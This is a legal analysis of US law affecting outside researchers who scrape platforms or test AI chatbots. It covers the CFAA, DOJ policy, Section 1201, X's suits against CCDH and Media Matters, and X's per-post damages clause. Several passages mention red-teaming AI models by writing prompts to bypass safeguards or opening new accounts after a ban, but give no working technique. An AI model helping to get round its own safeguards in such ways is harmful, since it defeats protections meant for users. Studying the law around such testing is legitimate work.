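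Under hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), the court entered a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. hiQ also had to delete its LinkedIn data and the software it had built around that data, and never again scrape the site, whether logged in or not. The judge had ruled against hiQ on contract grounds, but hiQ also agreed that LinkedIn had lost at least $5,000 and could establish liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to see password-protected pages. It made similar concessions under California's anti-hacking law, which doesn't require a $5,000 loss.

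ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that these concessions set no precedent, because the parties agreed to them without a judge's ruling. Farella Braun + Martel also concluded that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on public data survived. The contract ruling is a bigger problem for researchers. Two judges later rejected contract claims against the data company Bright Data over scraping it did without logging in, but many research methods require an account, and anyone who signs up for one accepts the terms.

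### The Justice Department's charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the U.S. Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. Researchers must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make the product or its users safer.

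A second change may matter more to people who study platforms. The department will decline most cases that rest only on breaking a contract, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). The announcement gave the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers had planned. The previous policy advised only that prosecution in such cases "may not be warranted".

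The policy was still in force in May 2026 as section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* stresses that it has no effect on private suits. Those are the suits a technology company would bring. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors either. The department can withdraw it without asking Congress, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. Since federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, a later administration could in principle prosecute research done while the policy was in force.

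Only some AI testing fits the definition of security research. A researcher who finds that a model leaks other users' data has found a security flaw, but one who finds that it gives Black and white job applicants different advice probably hasn't. The bias researcher could still rely on the part of the policy about contracts if all she did was break the terms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that good-faith AI research still has no clear legal safe harbor.

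That part stops helping once the company clearly withdraws its permission. Under the department's policy, prosecutors will not argue that a breach of terms automatically ended a user's authorization, but they will treat the user as unauthorized once the user receives and understands an unambiguous written order to stop. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line in the Power case.

### Asking a court first

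Researchers can ask a court to declare in advance that their plans are legal. But federal courts decide only real disputes, so researchers have to show that their plans are definite and that they face a credible threat of legal action.

Nobody had threatened to prosecute the *Sandvig* plaintiffs, but in 2018 Judge Bates accepted that the risk was real enough for part of their case to continue. The final ruling came nearly four years after they sued, which is a long time to delay a study. A similar suit against the government would probably be harder now, because the 2022 policy has made prosecution less likely.

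Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried the same approach against a company. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser tool that would let Facebook users empty their feeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. He also planned to study its effects on users who chose to take part. Meta had threatened legal action against the developer of a similar earlier tool, so Zuckerman did not release his and sued in 2024, according to the complaint in *Zuckerman v. Zuckerberg*.

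Zuckerman's main argument relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which is best known for shielding platforms from liability for what their users post, but it also protects people who supply tools for filtering out unwanted content. EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), which the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology joined, argued that Congress meant to protect tools that give users more control, including Zuckerman's. He also asked the court to declare that the tool would not violate the CFAA.

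In November 2024 the judge dismissed the suit as premature without ruling on these arguments, because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool. She left him free to sue again. Judges have good reason to wait, since details such as what data a tool collects could change the answer. But a researcher who finishes and releases a tool to get a ruling takes the legal risk that the ruling was meant to remove.

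hiQ did not have this problem because it already had a working product and a letter from LinkedIn. Suing first kept its data flowing for years, but it also gave LinkedIn an occasion to file counterclaims, and those ended in the $500,000 judgment. A researcher who sues over a vague threat may therefore lose for suing too early, while one with a strong enough dispute to get a ruling may provoke the claims she wanted to avoid.

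### Section 1201 and the request for an AI exemption

Congress passed Section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks, in 1998, largely to stop piracy of films, music and software. Because software is copyrighted, a researcher who breaks encryption to inspect a program may violate the law without copying anything illegally. A company can sue without showing a $5,000 loss, and it can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention even if it lost nothing.

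The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. One already covers good-faith security research on devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on computers whose owner or operator has authorized the work. The exemption suits someone testing a car or a voting machine bought secondhand. It doesn't easily fit an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer would have to agree to the test.

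In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for a separate exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI. They wanted to study harmful outputs from generative models, including biased and sexually explicit material, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Copyright Office refused.

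The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the main reason for the refusal. To get an exemption, petitioners have to show that Section 1201 itself is preventing lawful uses, and the Office concluded that the researchers' troubles came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not stop a company from closing an account or enforcing its terms.

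The Office also indicated that several common methods of red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, generally did not amount to circumvention under Section 1201. These included writing prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, working around limits on the number of requests, and opening a new account after a ban. A prompt may change what a model produces without unlocking the model's code. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy therefore called the decision a partial win.

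The Office's view is influential, but a judge in a private suit could disagree with it. The Center also warns that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption or other digital locks for AI research that isn't about security. This poses little risk to researchers who only type questions into a chatbot, but more to those who want to extract and examine the software behind it.

In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on October 28, 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security research exemption is among those up for renewal, so it looks likely to continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but its summary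 doesn't show whether AI research is one of them. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, opponents by February 22, 2027, and final replies are due by March 22. A petition for AI research would need stronger evidence than in 2024 that digital locks, rather than account bans, are blocking the work.

### A worked example: before and after a ban

Suppose a researcher pays for an account with an AI chatbot whose terms prohibit automated queries. She writes a script that logs in with her own password and asks the chatbot thousands of questions about tenants' rights, to test whether it gives worse answers to people with foreign names. She has broken the terms, so the company may close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

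She probably hasn't broken the CFAA. She logged in with her own password, and the script reached only the part of the service that she was paying to use. Under *Van Buren*, a forbidden purpose doesn't change that. The company could cite footnote 8 to argue that its contractual ban on automated queries restricts access, but the ban limits how she uses the service, not whether she may access it. Federal prosecutors would be unlikely to charge her under the current policy. Section 1201 shouldn't apply either, because she hasn't bypassed a technical access control.

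Now the company closes her account and emails her an order to stay off the service. She signs up again under another name and finishes the study. Her questions and script are the same, but she now has a serious CFAA problem. In the Ninth Circuit, her position resembles Power's after Facebook's letter. *hiQ* won't help much, because the chatbot requires a login. The Justice Department's policy on contract violations no longer protects her either, and she would struggle to argue that her study of unequal answers was security research.

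She still has defenses. If anyone with an email address can open an account, her lawyer could argue that the login does little to restrict access. If the company sent only an automatic suspension notice, she could say that it closed one account without clearly banning her from the service. The company would also have to prove its $5,000 loss. It would cite the staff time that counted in the Power case, and she would respond with *Van Buren*'s discussion of technological harm. These arguments might succeed, but several depend on facts, so she might have to go through discovery before a judge could rule on them.

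Section 1201 would probably still not apply, since the Copyright Office didn't regard opening a new account after a ban as circumvention. Borrowing a colleague's account wouldn't protect the banned researcher under the CFAA, because the court in the Power case held that recruiting someone else to get back in doesn't avoid liability. But another researcher who repeats the study independently, with her own account and no warning from the company, would be in the same legal position as the first researcher before the ban.

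## Suing researchers for breaking the terms of service

The chatbot researcher in the last example breached a contract when she ran her script, regardless of whether a judge would consider it hacking. Many outside testers are in the same position. The company still has to prove that the breach harmed it, which is difficult because copying a few thousand public posts costs a platform almost nothing.

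X Corp. has tried two ways around this. In 2023 it sued a nonprofit for the advertising revenue X had lost after the nonprofit published its findings. After a judge dismissed the suit, X added a price for mass data collection to its terms of service.

### How the Center for Countering Digital Hate got its data

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) consists of two linked nonprofits, one in Washington and one in London. It publishes free reports on hate speech and misinformation and presses companies to act on them. It accepted Twitter's terms when it opened an account in 2019. Those terms banned scraping without the company's consent but didn't define "scraping".

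In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a report called "Toxic Twitter". Musk had let tens of thousands of banned users return. CCDH picked ten of them and estimated that their accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. It collected 9,615 of their tweets with SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's own search function, and described the method in the report.

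CCDH also used Brandwatch, a service that companies pay to track what people say about them online. Twitter licensed tweets to Brandwatch under a 2020 contract that barred Brandwatch from sharing them with outsiders. CCDH was not a customer. According to X, the European Climate Foundation (ECF), a Dutch subscriber, had shared its login with CCDH since at least early 2021. CCDH cited Brandwatch data in a 2021 report that blamed twelve people for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media, and again in a 2022 article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen.

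### X's claims

Twitter, which had just renamed itself X, sued on July 31, 2023, and added ECF as a defendant a week later. It accused CCDH's American arm of breach of contract for the scraping. Its other three claims concerned the Brandwatch login: violating the CFAA, interfering with X's contract with Brandwatch, and inducing Brandwatch to break that contract.

X said that at least eight regular advertisers had paused spending after seeing CCDH's publications, and that at least five other companies had put planned campaigns on hold. It claimed losses of "at least tens of millions of dollars", and gave the same figure for the scraping claim as for the two contract claims about Brandwatch, although the scraping claim involved different data and partly different publications.

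X did not sue for defamation, the usual claim when a company says that false statements have damaged it. To win, X would have had to show that CCDH's statements were false and, because X is a public figure, that CCDH knew they were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. CCDH argued that X could not show this and did not want to open X's platform to discovery. When the judge asked why X had left the claim out, its lawyer replied that "we simply did not bring it".

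On March 25, 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court in San Francisco threw out all four claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024). He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

### How California's anti-SLAPP law works

Under California's anti-SLAPP law, the defendant first has to show that the claims arise from speech on a public issue, or from conduct that furthers such speech. The plaintiff then has to show a reasonable probability of winning, or the judge strikes the claims. The law doesn't cover federal claims, so CCDH had to challenge the CFAA claim with an ordinary motion to dismiss.

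California's anti-SLAPP law protects defendants less in federal court than in state court. If the defendant argues only that the claims have no legal basis, as CCDH did, a federal judge applies the same test as on a motion to dismiss. If the defendant disputes the facts, the plaintiff can get discovery before the judge rules. A defendant in federal court therefore mainly gains the chance to recover legal fees.

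X argued that its suit was about how CCDH got the data, not what CCDH said. It relied on a case in which a screenwriter sued producers for using his script without paying him. Making the film was protected speech, but the alleged wrong was the failure to pay, so the anti-SLAPP law didn't apply in that case.

Breyer rejected the comparison. California courts treat gathering information for publication as protected activity in its own right, so even a suit confined to CCDH's methods would have met the first step. Whether CCDH had broken a contract or a law to get the data was a question for the second step. X also had to prove damages for each of its state-law claims, and all the damages it alleged came from advertisers reacting to CCDH's publications. At the hearing, X conceded that none of the losses it alleged would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the tweets and thrown them away.

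### Why X could not recover lost advertising

Under California law, someone who breaks a contract owes compensation for losses that result directly from the breach. They owe compensation for more remote losses only if they knew, or should have known, when they made the contract that such losses were likely. The classic example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier was a week late delivering its broken crankshaft to the workshop making a new one. The carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because the owner had never told him that the mill couldn't run without the part.

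X's loss followed only indirectly from the scraping. CCDH scraped some tweets and wrote a report about them, advertisers read or heard about the report, and some stopped buying ads. X therefore had to show that CCDH could have foreseen this in 2019, when it accepted the terms. Breyer found that implausible because Twitter in 2019 had policies meant to limit harmful content, and conservative users were suing it for being too strict. CCDH could not have expected Musk to buy the company and let banned users back.

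X replied that its terms warn users that its policies may change, and that users accept each new version by continuing to use the platform. The judge said this argument would make any change foreseeable, and so make the foreseeability requirement meaningless. X had also alleged that CCDH accepted only the 2019 terms. Even the version in force when CCDH published its report dated from June 2022, before Musk owned the company.

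This is the weakest part of the ruling. CCDH exists to criticize platforms, and in 2019 it could have foreseen that criticism might put off advertisers, even if it could not have foreseen the particular circumstances. Guy Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University, also has doubts about the foreseeability analysis. He points out in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* that a platform can probably solve the problem by having users accept new terms that warn them of such losses. Even without a warning, a researcher who joined X after the suit made the news could hardly claim not to have foreseen that critical findings would cost X advertising.

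Breyer's second objection under contract law depended less on dates. Courts generally refuse to award damages for harm to reputation in contract cases, because such losses are speculative and the parties are unlikely to have had them in mind. X said that it had lost measurable revenue, not just reputation. Breyer replied that being able to measure the loss didn't show that anyone had contemplated it when CCDH opened its account.

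### The First Amendment limit on damages

The First Amendment limits when a court can order a critic of X to pay damages, although it doesn't stop X from banning the critic. The Supreme Court applied that limit on damages in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The televangelist Jerry Falwell had sued the magazine for libel and emotional distress over a crude parody of him. The Court held that a public figure must meet the strict standard for defamation to collect damages for a publication, even when suing under another kind of claim.

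X's lawyers cited *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which the Court allowed a contract-like claim against the press to proceed. Two newspapers had promised Cohen, a source, that they would keep his name secret. They printed it anyway, and his employer fired him the same day. Because what the papers printed was true, Cohen could not have sued for defamation, so his lawsuit was not a way around defamation law. The papers had also specifically promised not to print his name, whereas CCDH had made no promise to X about what it would publish.

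Undercover reporting is a closer comparison. ABC journalists secretly filmed how the grocery chain Food Lion handled food, and the chain sued over how they got the footage. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that Food Lion could not recover damages for sales it lost as a result of the broadcast. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit allowed Planned Parenthood to recover some security costs from anti-abortion activists who had infiltrated its conferences and clinics and secretly filmed its staff. Planned Parenthood would probably have needed that security even if the activists had never released a video.

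Breyer used these cases to distinguish between losses that the defendant's conduct causes directly and losses that arise because other people react to what the defendant publishes. X had alleged only the second kind, so he could reject its claim for damages without deciding whether CCDH's report was accurate.

This argument gives researchers more lasting protection than the one about 2019 because a company can't remove it by changing its terms. But it protects them only against claims for losses caused by publication. A company can still sue for the costs of slowed service or repairs if it can show that the testing itself caused them. A company that seeks only a court order to stop doesn't have to claim lost advertising, but it would still have to show a harm that justified the order.

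### X's attempt to find other losses

At the hearing, X offered to add such costs to its complaint. Its lawyer said that staff had spent "dozens, if not over a hundred" hours finding out what CCDH had taken and how. The lawyer also said that anti-scraping measures had cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, and that X had paid for servers to handle the requests.

Breyer agreed that these costs would not raise the same First Amendment problem, but he refused to let X add them. CCDH's report had explained which tool it used and how many tweets it collected, so he saw little left to investigate. He also found it implausible that collecting 9,615 tweets had burdened the servers. For comparison, the hiQ judges had noted that LinkedIn blocks about 95 million automated scraping attempts every day. Breyer concluded that if X had spent money because of CCDH, it did so to protect its image, which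 CCDH could not have foreseen in 2019. He also suspected X of wanting to prolong the case to make CCDH spend more on lawyers, and pointed to X's similar suit against the watchdog Media Matters.

This part of the ruling depended heavily on the scale of the data collection. A study that collected 50 million posts might well add a measurable load to a platform's servers, and a judge would find it much harder to dismiss the engineers' hours as an excuse. Researchers who want to benefit from this part of the ruling should collect no more data than they need and publish how they collected it.

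### The Brandwatch claims

To support its CFAA claim, X said it had spent more than $5,000 on internal investigations and lawyers. Following *Van Buren*, Breyer dismissed the claim because those costs didn't result from technological harm. CCDH had not altered or deleted anything, and the servers it accessed belonged to Brandwatch, not X.

That reasoning helps researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision against Power Ventures, where Facebook met the threshold with staff time. *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers* (2024), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Power had not corrupted or deleted any data either. The post agrees with Breyer and says the Power case was wrongly decided, but finds it unclear how both rulings can be good law. Breyer did distinguish a later case that Facebook had won on similar grounds. Facebook's staff had closed accounts and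 blocked access to the company's own systems, whereas X could not shut CCDH out of Brandwatch. A platform that investigates a breach of its own servers could use that distinction against a researcher.

The two remaining claims required X to show that CCDH had caused Brandwatch to break its contract. X said that Brandwatch had promised to keep the tweets secure, and that CCDH's access was itself the breach. The judge agreed with CCDH that any lapse in Brandwatch's security had to come before CCDH could get in, so CCDH's access could not have caused it. The damages X sought for these claims also came from advertisers' reactions, and failed for the same constitutional reason as the contract damages.

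### What the ruling left open

CCDH had also argued that using Twitter's search function through SNScrape wasn't the "scraping" that the terms prohibited, and that a ban on such research would violate public policy. Breyer did not decide either point because X had no recoverable damages. He also did not decide whether CCDH's use of ECF's login was "without authorization" under the CFAA. He rejected CCDH's argument that the cost of the litigation was a reason to dismiss the suit, writing that "the law does not bar big companies from suing small nonprofits" if the suit is otherwise sound.

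The ban on scraping therefore survived, and X's case for it is stronger than its claim for lost advertising suggests. CCDH chose to open an account and accept the terms. Under *Cohen*, publishers have to keep their promises like anyone else. If a worthy purpose excused a breach, every scraper would claim to have one, and judges would have to decide whose research deserved protection. The borrowed login is even harder to defend, because X alleged that ECF had promised Brandwatch to keep its password confidential.

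X told the judge that the case was really about data security. It argued that users expect to be able to delete or edit their tweets, but lose that control once someone has copied them. The judge answered that anyone could have read these tweets, and that the ten accounts had already drawn 2.5 billion views. That answer is convincing for ten prominent accounts whose owners wanted an audience, but less so for a permanent archive of ordinary people's posts, including ones they later regretted. Privacy regulators have said that public posts can still be protected personal data.

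In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), three civil liberties groups, the ACLU, EFF and Knight Institute, told the appeals court that X's contract claim was a defamation suit in disguise. They also asked the court to decide a question the judge had avoided, whether public policy makes X's scraping ban unenforceable. California courts won't enforce a contract term if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in doing so. The groups found such a policy in the First Amendment, the state constitution and the anti-SLAPP law, which all protect speech on public issues. Journalists and researchers often can't speak about a platform without first collecting data from it, so the groups argued that courts should not enforce a scraping ban against them. On the CFAA, they warned that X's theory would make it a crime for family members to share a password.

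The public policy argument would help researchers more than a ruling on damages, because it would protect them even against a company that could prove a real loss. But a judge would have to weigh the interests in each case, so a researcher could not be sure of the outcome before starting a study, and might have to go through discovery about how she handled the data. The argument also concerns public information, so it applies much better to the scraped tweets than to the Brandwatch login.

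### The appeal

X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026. The judges seemed skeptical, according to Law360. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. In early December the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* page still listed the case as awaiting a decision.

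A ruling for CCDH could help other researchers a lot or hardly at all, depending on the judges' reasoning. If they hold only that nobody could have foreseen the losses in 2019, platforms can respond by adding a warning to their terms. If they hold that the First Amendment bars platforms from recovering losses caused by publication in contract cases, the ruling will bind every federal trial court in California and the other western states. CCDH won in the trial court in less than eight months, which is quick for a federal case, but more than three years after X sued, that win is still not final.

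### The Bright Data rulings

Bright Data sells scraped data on a huge scale, and Meta and X both sued it in the same federal district. It had no public-interest purpose or critical findings to defend, so the judges had to address the terms of service more directly than Breyer did.

Meta lost its contract claim against Bright Data in January 2024. Rub explains that Bright Data had scraped Facebook and Instagram without logging in, and the judge held that this was not "use" of the platforms under their terms. Bright Data had once had accounts, but Meta's terms did not clearly say that the ban on scraping continued after an account closed. A researcher who studies only public pages while logged out could make the same argument. She would have to check the platform's terms first, because the ruling depended on Meta's wording, and a platform can rewrite its terms to cover visitors without accounts.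 Even then, someone who never clicked "I agree" may not have accepted them.

In *X v. Bright Data*, Judge William Alsup dismissed all of X's claims on May 9, 2024. He considered Bright Data's access to X's systems separately from its sale of the data. *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers* recounts that X had tied its losses to the sales and had not alleged specific harm from the access. Alsup's ruling on access resembles Breyer's and has the same weakness, because a platform with evidence of overloaded servers can write a better complaint.

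Alsup rejected the claims about selling the data because they conflicted with copyright law. Contracts depend on state law, which has to give way when it undermines federal law. People who post on X own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a license to use them. Copyright law also permits some copying without the owner's consent as fair use, which can include copying for criticism or research. If X could enforce its ban on all scraping, it could stop people from copying posts it doesn't own, even when federal law allows the copying. Because X was willing to sell the same data, Alsup thought its main interest was in being paid for the use of information, which is much the same interest that copyright law already regulates.

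Rub considers this the most important of the three 2024 rulings because a platform can't escape it by rewriting its terms. If other courts adopt it, he thinks it could threaten almost every scraping ban. But a platform that bans scraping to protect its users' privacy, and doesn't sell their data itself, could argue that its interest differs from a copyright owner's. The theory also concerns copying, so it would probably do little for a researcher sued for opening test accounts under invented names.

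Other trial judges don't have to follow Alsup, and Rub doubted that Alsup's opinion would be final even in that case. The Ninth Circuit has repeatedly refused, under a related doctrine, to let copyright law override contracts. Breyer and Alsup both quoted that court's warning in *hiQ* against letting platforms control public information, but LinkedIn eventually won *hiQ* by enforcing its user agreement.

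### X's price for mass data collection

Less than seven months after Breyer's ruling, X addressed the missing damages by adding a liquidated damages clause to its terms. The clause covered users who break the terms while accessing large numbers of posts. X published the new terms on October 16, 2024, and they took effect on November 15, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*. The Knight Institute (2024) said the change appeared to be a response to the CCDH ruling and would stifle research.

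Under X's terms, a user owes "$15,000 USD per 1,000,000 posts" for "requesting, viewing, or accessing" more than a million posts in any 24-hour period, according to *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access US* (2026) by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Users in the EU and the UK owe 15,000 euros instead. ConductAtlas reports that the clause was still in the terms that took effect on October 9, 2026. The terms also ban scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without X's written consent, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

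Suppose a university team studying an election scrapes 10 million posts a day for three days. At $15,000 per million posts, it would owe $150,000 a day, or $450,000 in all. X would not have to show that it had lost advertisers or spent time on repairs. Liability is "joint and several", so X could demand the whole sum from any one of the people responsible, such as a doctoral student who ran the script. Liability also extends to those who induce or facilitate a breach, as ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access* notes, so a university or funder might be at risk too.

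CCDH would have owed nothing under the clause, because its 9,615 tweets were less than 1% of the threshold. Even at the clause's rate, it would have owed about $144, while X was suing for tens of millions. A team could stay under the threshold by spreading out its collection. At 900,000 posts a day, the 30 million posts in the election study would take 34 days to collect, and that delay may ruin a study of an election. The team would still be breaking the ban on scraping, but X would have to prove its actual losses.

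American courts generally enforce liquidated damages if the loss was hard to estimate in advance and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it, but not if the sum works as a penalty. X has chosen Texas law for most of its users, and Texas courts may also refuse to enforce the sum if the actual loss turns out to be far smaller.

X could argue that the server costs and lost data sales caused by one scraper are hard to estimate. The charge also rises with the number of posts, as a reasonable forecast of the loss should. It has some relation to market prices too, since it is three times the price of the same number of tweets under Twitter's $5,000 plan in 2023.

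A researcher would reply that customers on the plan paid for data that Twitter delivered, while her team collected public posts at little cost to X. The charge is also the same whether someone views posts or resells them. *Twitter's New Liquidated Damages Clause* (Telman, 2024) quotes wording that lets X claim the sum "in addition to all other legal remedies". If X can collect its actual losses as well, the sum looks less like an estimate of those losses and more like a punishment. The terms also require users to accept that the charge is reasonable and not a penalty (Data Phoenix, *The social media platform X may be looking to license its content*), but a judge doesn't have to agree.

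X would probably have a good chance of winning a lawsuit against a company that copied hundreds of millions of posts to sell them, but the outcome of a suit against a university team is much less certain. A team that receives a demand for $450,000 would still have to spend heavily on lawyers to find out, and many universities would prefer to stop the study.

The clause also avoids much of Breyer's reasoning. Anyone who accepts the current terms can foresee the charge, because it is written in them. X's claim would depend on the number of posts, not on advertisers' reactions, so X could sue without mentioning the researcher's findings. She could still argue that X was using the clause to punish her for her findings, but she would need evidence, such as proof that X ignored commercial scrapers who took as many posts. She could also still make the broader arguments from public policy and copyright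 law, since neither depends on how X calculates its losses.

She would probably have to make those arguments in Texas. X's 2024 terms moved users' disputes there from California, as ABA Journal's *Your lawsuit against X is required to be filed in Texas* reported. The terms named courts in the Northern District of Texas and Tarrant County, although X's new headquarters are in a different federal district. The current terms require users outside the EU, the UK and a few other European countries to litigate in Wichita or Tarrant County under Texas law. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) added in September that disputes will go to arbitration if those courts can't hear them. A Texas judge would not have to follow Breyer or Alsup and might not apply California's anti-SLAPP law or its public policy on speech. An arbitrator's decision would be harder to appeal than a judge's and would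 usually set no precedent.

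## Suing over published findings

When X sued CCDH, it avoided claiming that the group's findings were false. Less than four months later, it sued Media Matters for America, a progressive nonprofit in Washington that monitors the US media, and did claim that the nonprofit's findings were false. Three years later, no court has decided whether Media Matters misled anyone. The two sides have spent most of that time fighting over where X may sue and which documents each must hand over.

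### The report and the test behind it

On November 16, 2023, Media Matters published *As Musk endorses antisemitic conspiracy theory, X has been placing ads* (Hananoki, 2023), with screenshots of ads for Apple, Bravo, IBM, Oracle and Xfinity next to posts praising Hitler and the Nazi Party. The reporter, Hananoki, offered the screenshots as evidence against a claim by Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, that brands were "protected from the risk of being next to" toxic posts. He wrote that "we recently found" the ads but did not explain how. IBM suspended its advertising on X that day, and Apple and Comcast soon followed.

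X sued Media Matters and Hananoki four days later. X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) describes what X found in its records of the account behind the screenshots. The account was more than 30 days old, so it avoided a filter that X applies to ads for new users. It followed only 30 accounts, compared with an average of 219 for an active user, and all 30 belonged to extremists or large brands. Media Matters then scrolled and refreshed until the account was getting 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as a typical user. According to X, nobody else saw the IBM, Comcast or Oracle ads next to those posts, and at most one other person saw the Apple ad.

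X accused Media Matters of engineering rare pairings and presenting them as what ordinary users see, but not of faking the screenshots. X also complained that Media Matters had made the account private and cropped the screenshots, so readers could not tell which other accounts it followed.

Media Matters responded with a motion to dismiss, which Techdirt's *Media Matters’ Very Strong Response To Elon Musk’s Very Dumb Lawsuit* quotes at length. Media Matters said that it had never claimed the pairings were common, and that X admitted they could happen. It also argued that it had no control over where X placed ads, so no amount of scrolling would have produced the screenshots if X's safeguards had worked.

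### The dispute over method

The two sides largely agree on what happened but disagree about what it showed. Media Matters had good evidence that X's safeguards could fail. Yaccarino had told advertisers that they were protected, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim like that. The X account Media Matters used was unusual, but some users do follow extremists, and X allows them to.

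X has a better argument about what readers would have concluded. According to the headline, X "has been placing" ads next to pro-Nazi content, which suggests a regular practice. An advertiser deciding whether to leave would want to know how often this happened, but the article gave no way to judge. Turley (2024), in *Why Musk's Lawsuit Against Media Matters . . . Matters*, takes X's side and stresses that two of the defendants did not deny knowing about the alleged manipulation. That proves little, because defendants who ask a judge to dismiss a case usually don't contest the facts at that stage.

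X's figures don't show how rare the problem was. X calculated that the pairings in the article made up about one in 110 million of the impressions it served that day, but this counts only the examples that Media Matters published, not every ad that ran next to a Nazi post. X also said that 99% of its measured ad placements in 2023 were next to content that met an industry safety standard. On a platform with 500 million users, the other 1% could be many ads.

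AI auditors often work as Media Matters did. In red teaming, they report the unusual prompts that made a model fail, and a developer can reply that no ordinary user would have typed them. Suppose an auditor gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot in three of 1,000 attempts. This shows that the safeguard can fail, but a report that mentions only the three failures could lead readers to think the safeguard usually fails. How much the rarity matters depends on the harm. Someone determined to get dangerous instructions can also try 1,000 times, so a low failure rate offers little protection. An advertiser worried about its image has more reason to care how many people saw its ad.

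Media Matters could have avoided much of this dispute by describing the account it used and stating the number of attempts. CCDH did describe its method, which helped it in court. But disclosure can also show the company which of its terms the researcher broke. An AI auditor's disclosure may also help people misuse the model, but auditors can usually publish the number of attempts and the failure rate without the prompts.

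### What X has to prove

X's main claim against Media Matters is business disparagement. Under Texas law, a company has to prove that the defendant published false and damaging statements about its business, with malice and without a legal privilege to do so, and that the statements caused a specific financial loss. Defamation is similar but protects reputation, and courts sometimes presume the harm. As a public figure, X also has to show that Media Matters knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were.

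X added two claims that Media Matters had interfered with its business, one over existing advertising contracts and one over future deals. Media Matters replied that X had not identified any contract that obliged an advertiser to keep buying ads. X asked for damages and for a court order that would take the article down even before trial.

Several commentators think the case should have failed at once because the screenshots were real. Above the Law, a legal news site, argued that X admits this in its complaint. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because Texas courts accept that a publication can be defamatory if it omits or arranges facts in a way that creates a false impression, even when every sentence is true. X would still have to prove that Media Matters knew it was creating a false impression or recklessly ignored the risk. The private account and cropped images are some evidence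 of that, but reporters also have innocent reasons to use both.

This is a more conventional lawsuit than the one against CCDH, because X must prove that the published findings were false. If it succeeds, lost advertising is the natural measure of its damages. X doesn't need to show that anyone broke its terms of service, so a researcher who uses only public pages and obeys every rule can still face this kind of suit.

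### Why the choice of court mattered

X filed this case in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, although its headquarters were then in San Francisco, Media Matters is based in Washington, and Hananoki lives in Maryland. X's terms required disputes to go to courts in San Francisco, and X had relied on that clause when it sued CCDH.

Critics accused Musk of shopping for a favorable judge. The case went first to Judge Mark Pittman, who recused himself, and then to Judge Reed O'Connor, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. O'Connor had invested in Tesla, Musk's car company. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock* that O'Connor stayed on the case but stepped aside, without explanation, from X's suit against the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertising industry group. X can't have been certain of getting O'Connor, since the court first assigned the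 case to Pittman.

Media Matters could not use Texas's anti-SLAPP law because it was sued in federal court. When a federal court hears a state-law claim between parties from different states, it applies state law to the substance of the dispute and federal rules to the procedure. Anti-SLAPP laws involve both, because they protect speech by freezing discovery and making the plaintiff produce evidence early, which federal rules already govern. In *Klocke v. Watson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Texas law conflicts with those rules and so doesn't apply in federal court. Federal appeals courts in New York, Atlanta and Washington have reached similar conclusions about other anti-SLAPP laws. The Ninth Circuit has let defendants use parts of California's, which is how CCDH could use it.

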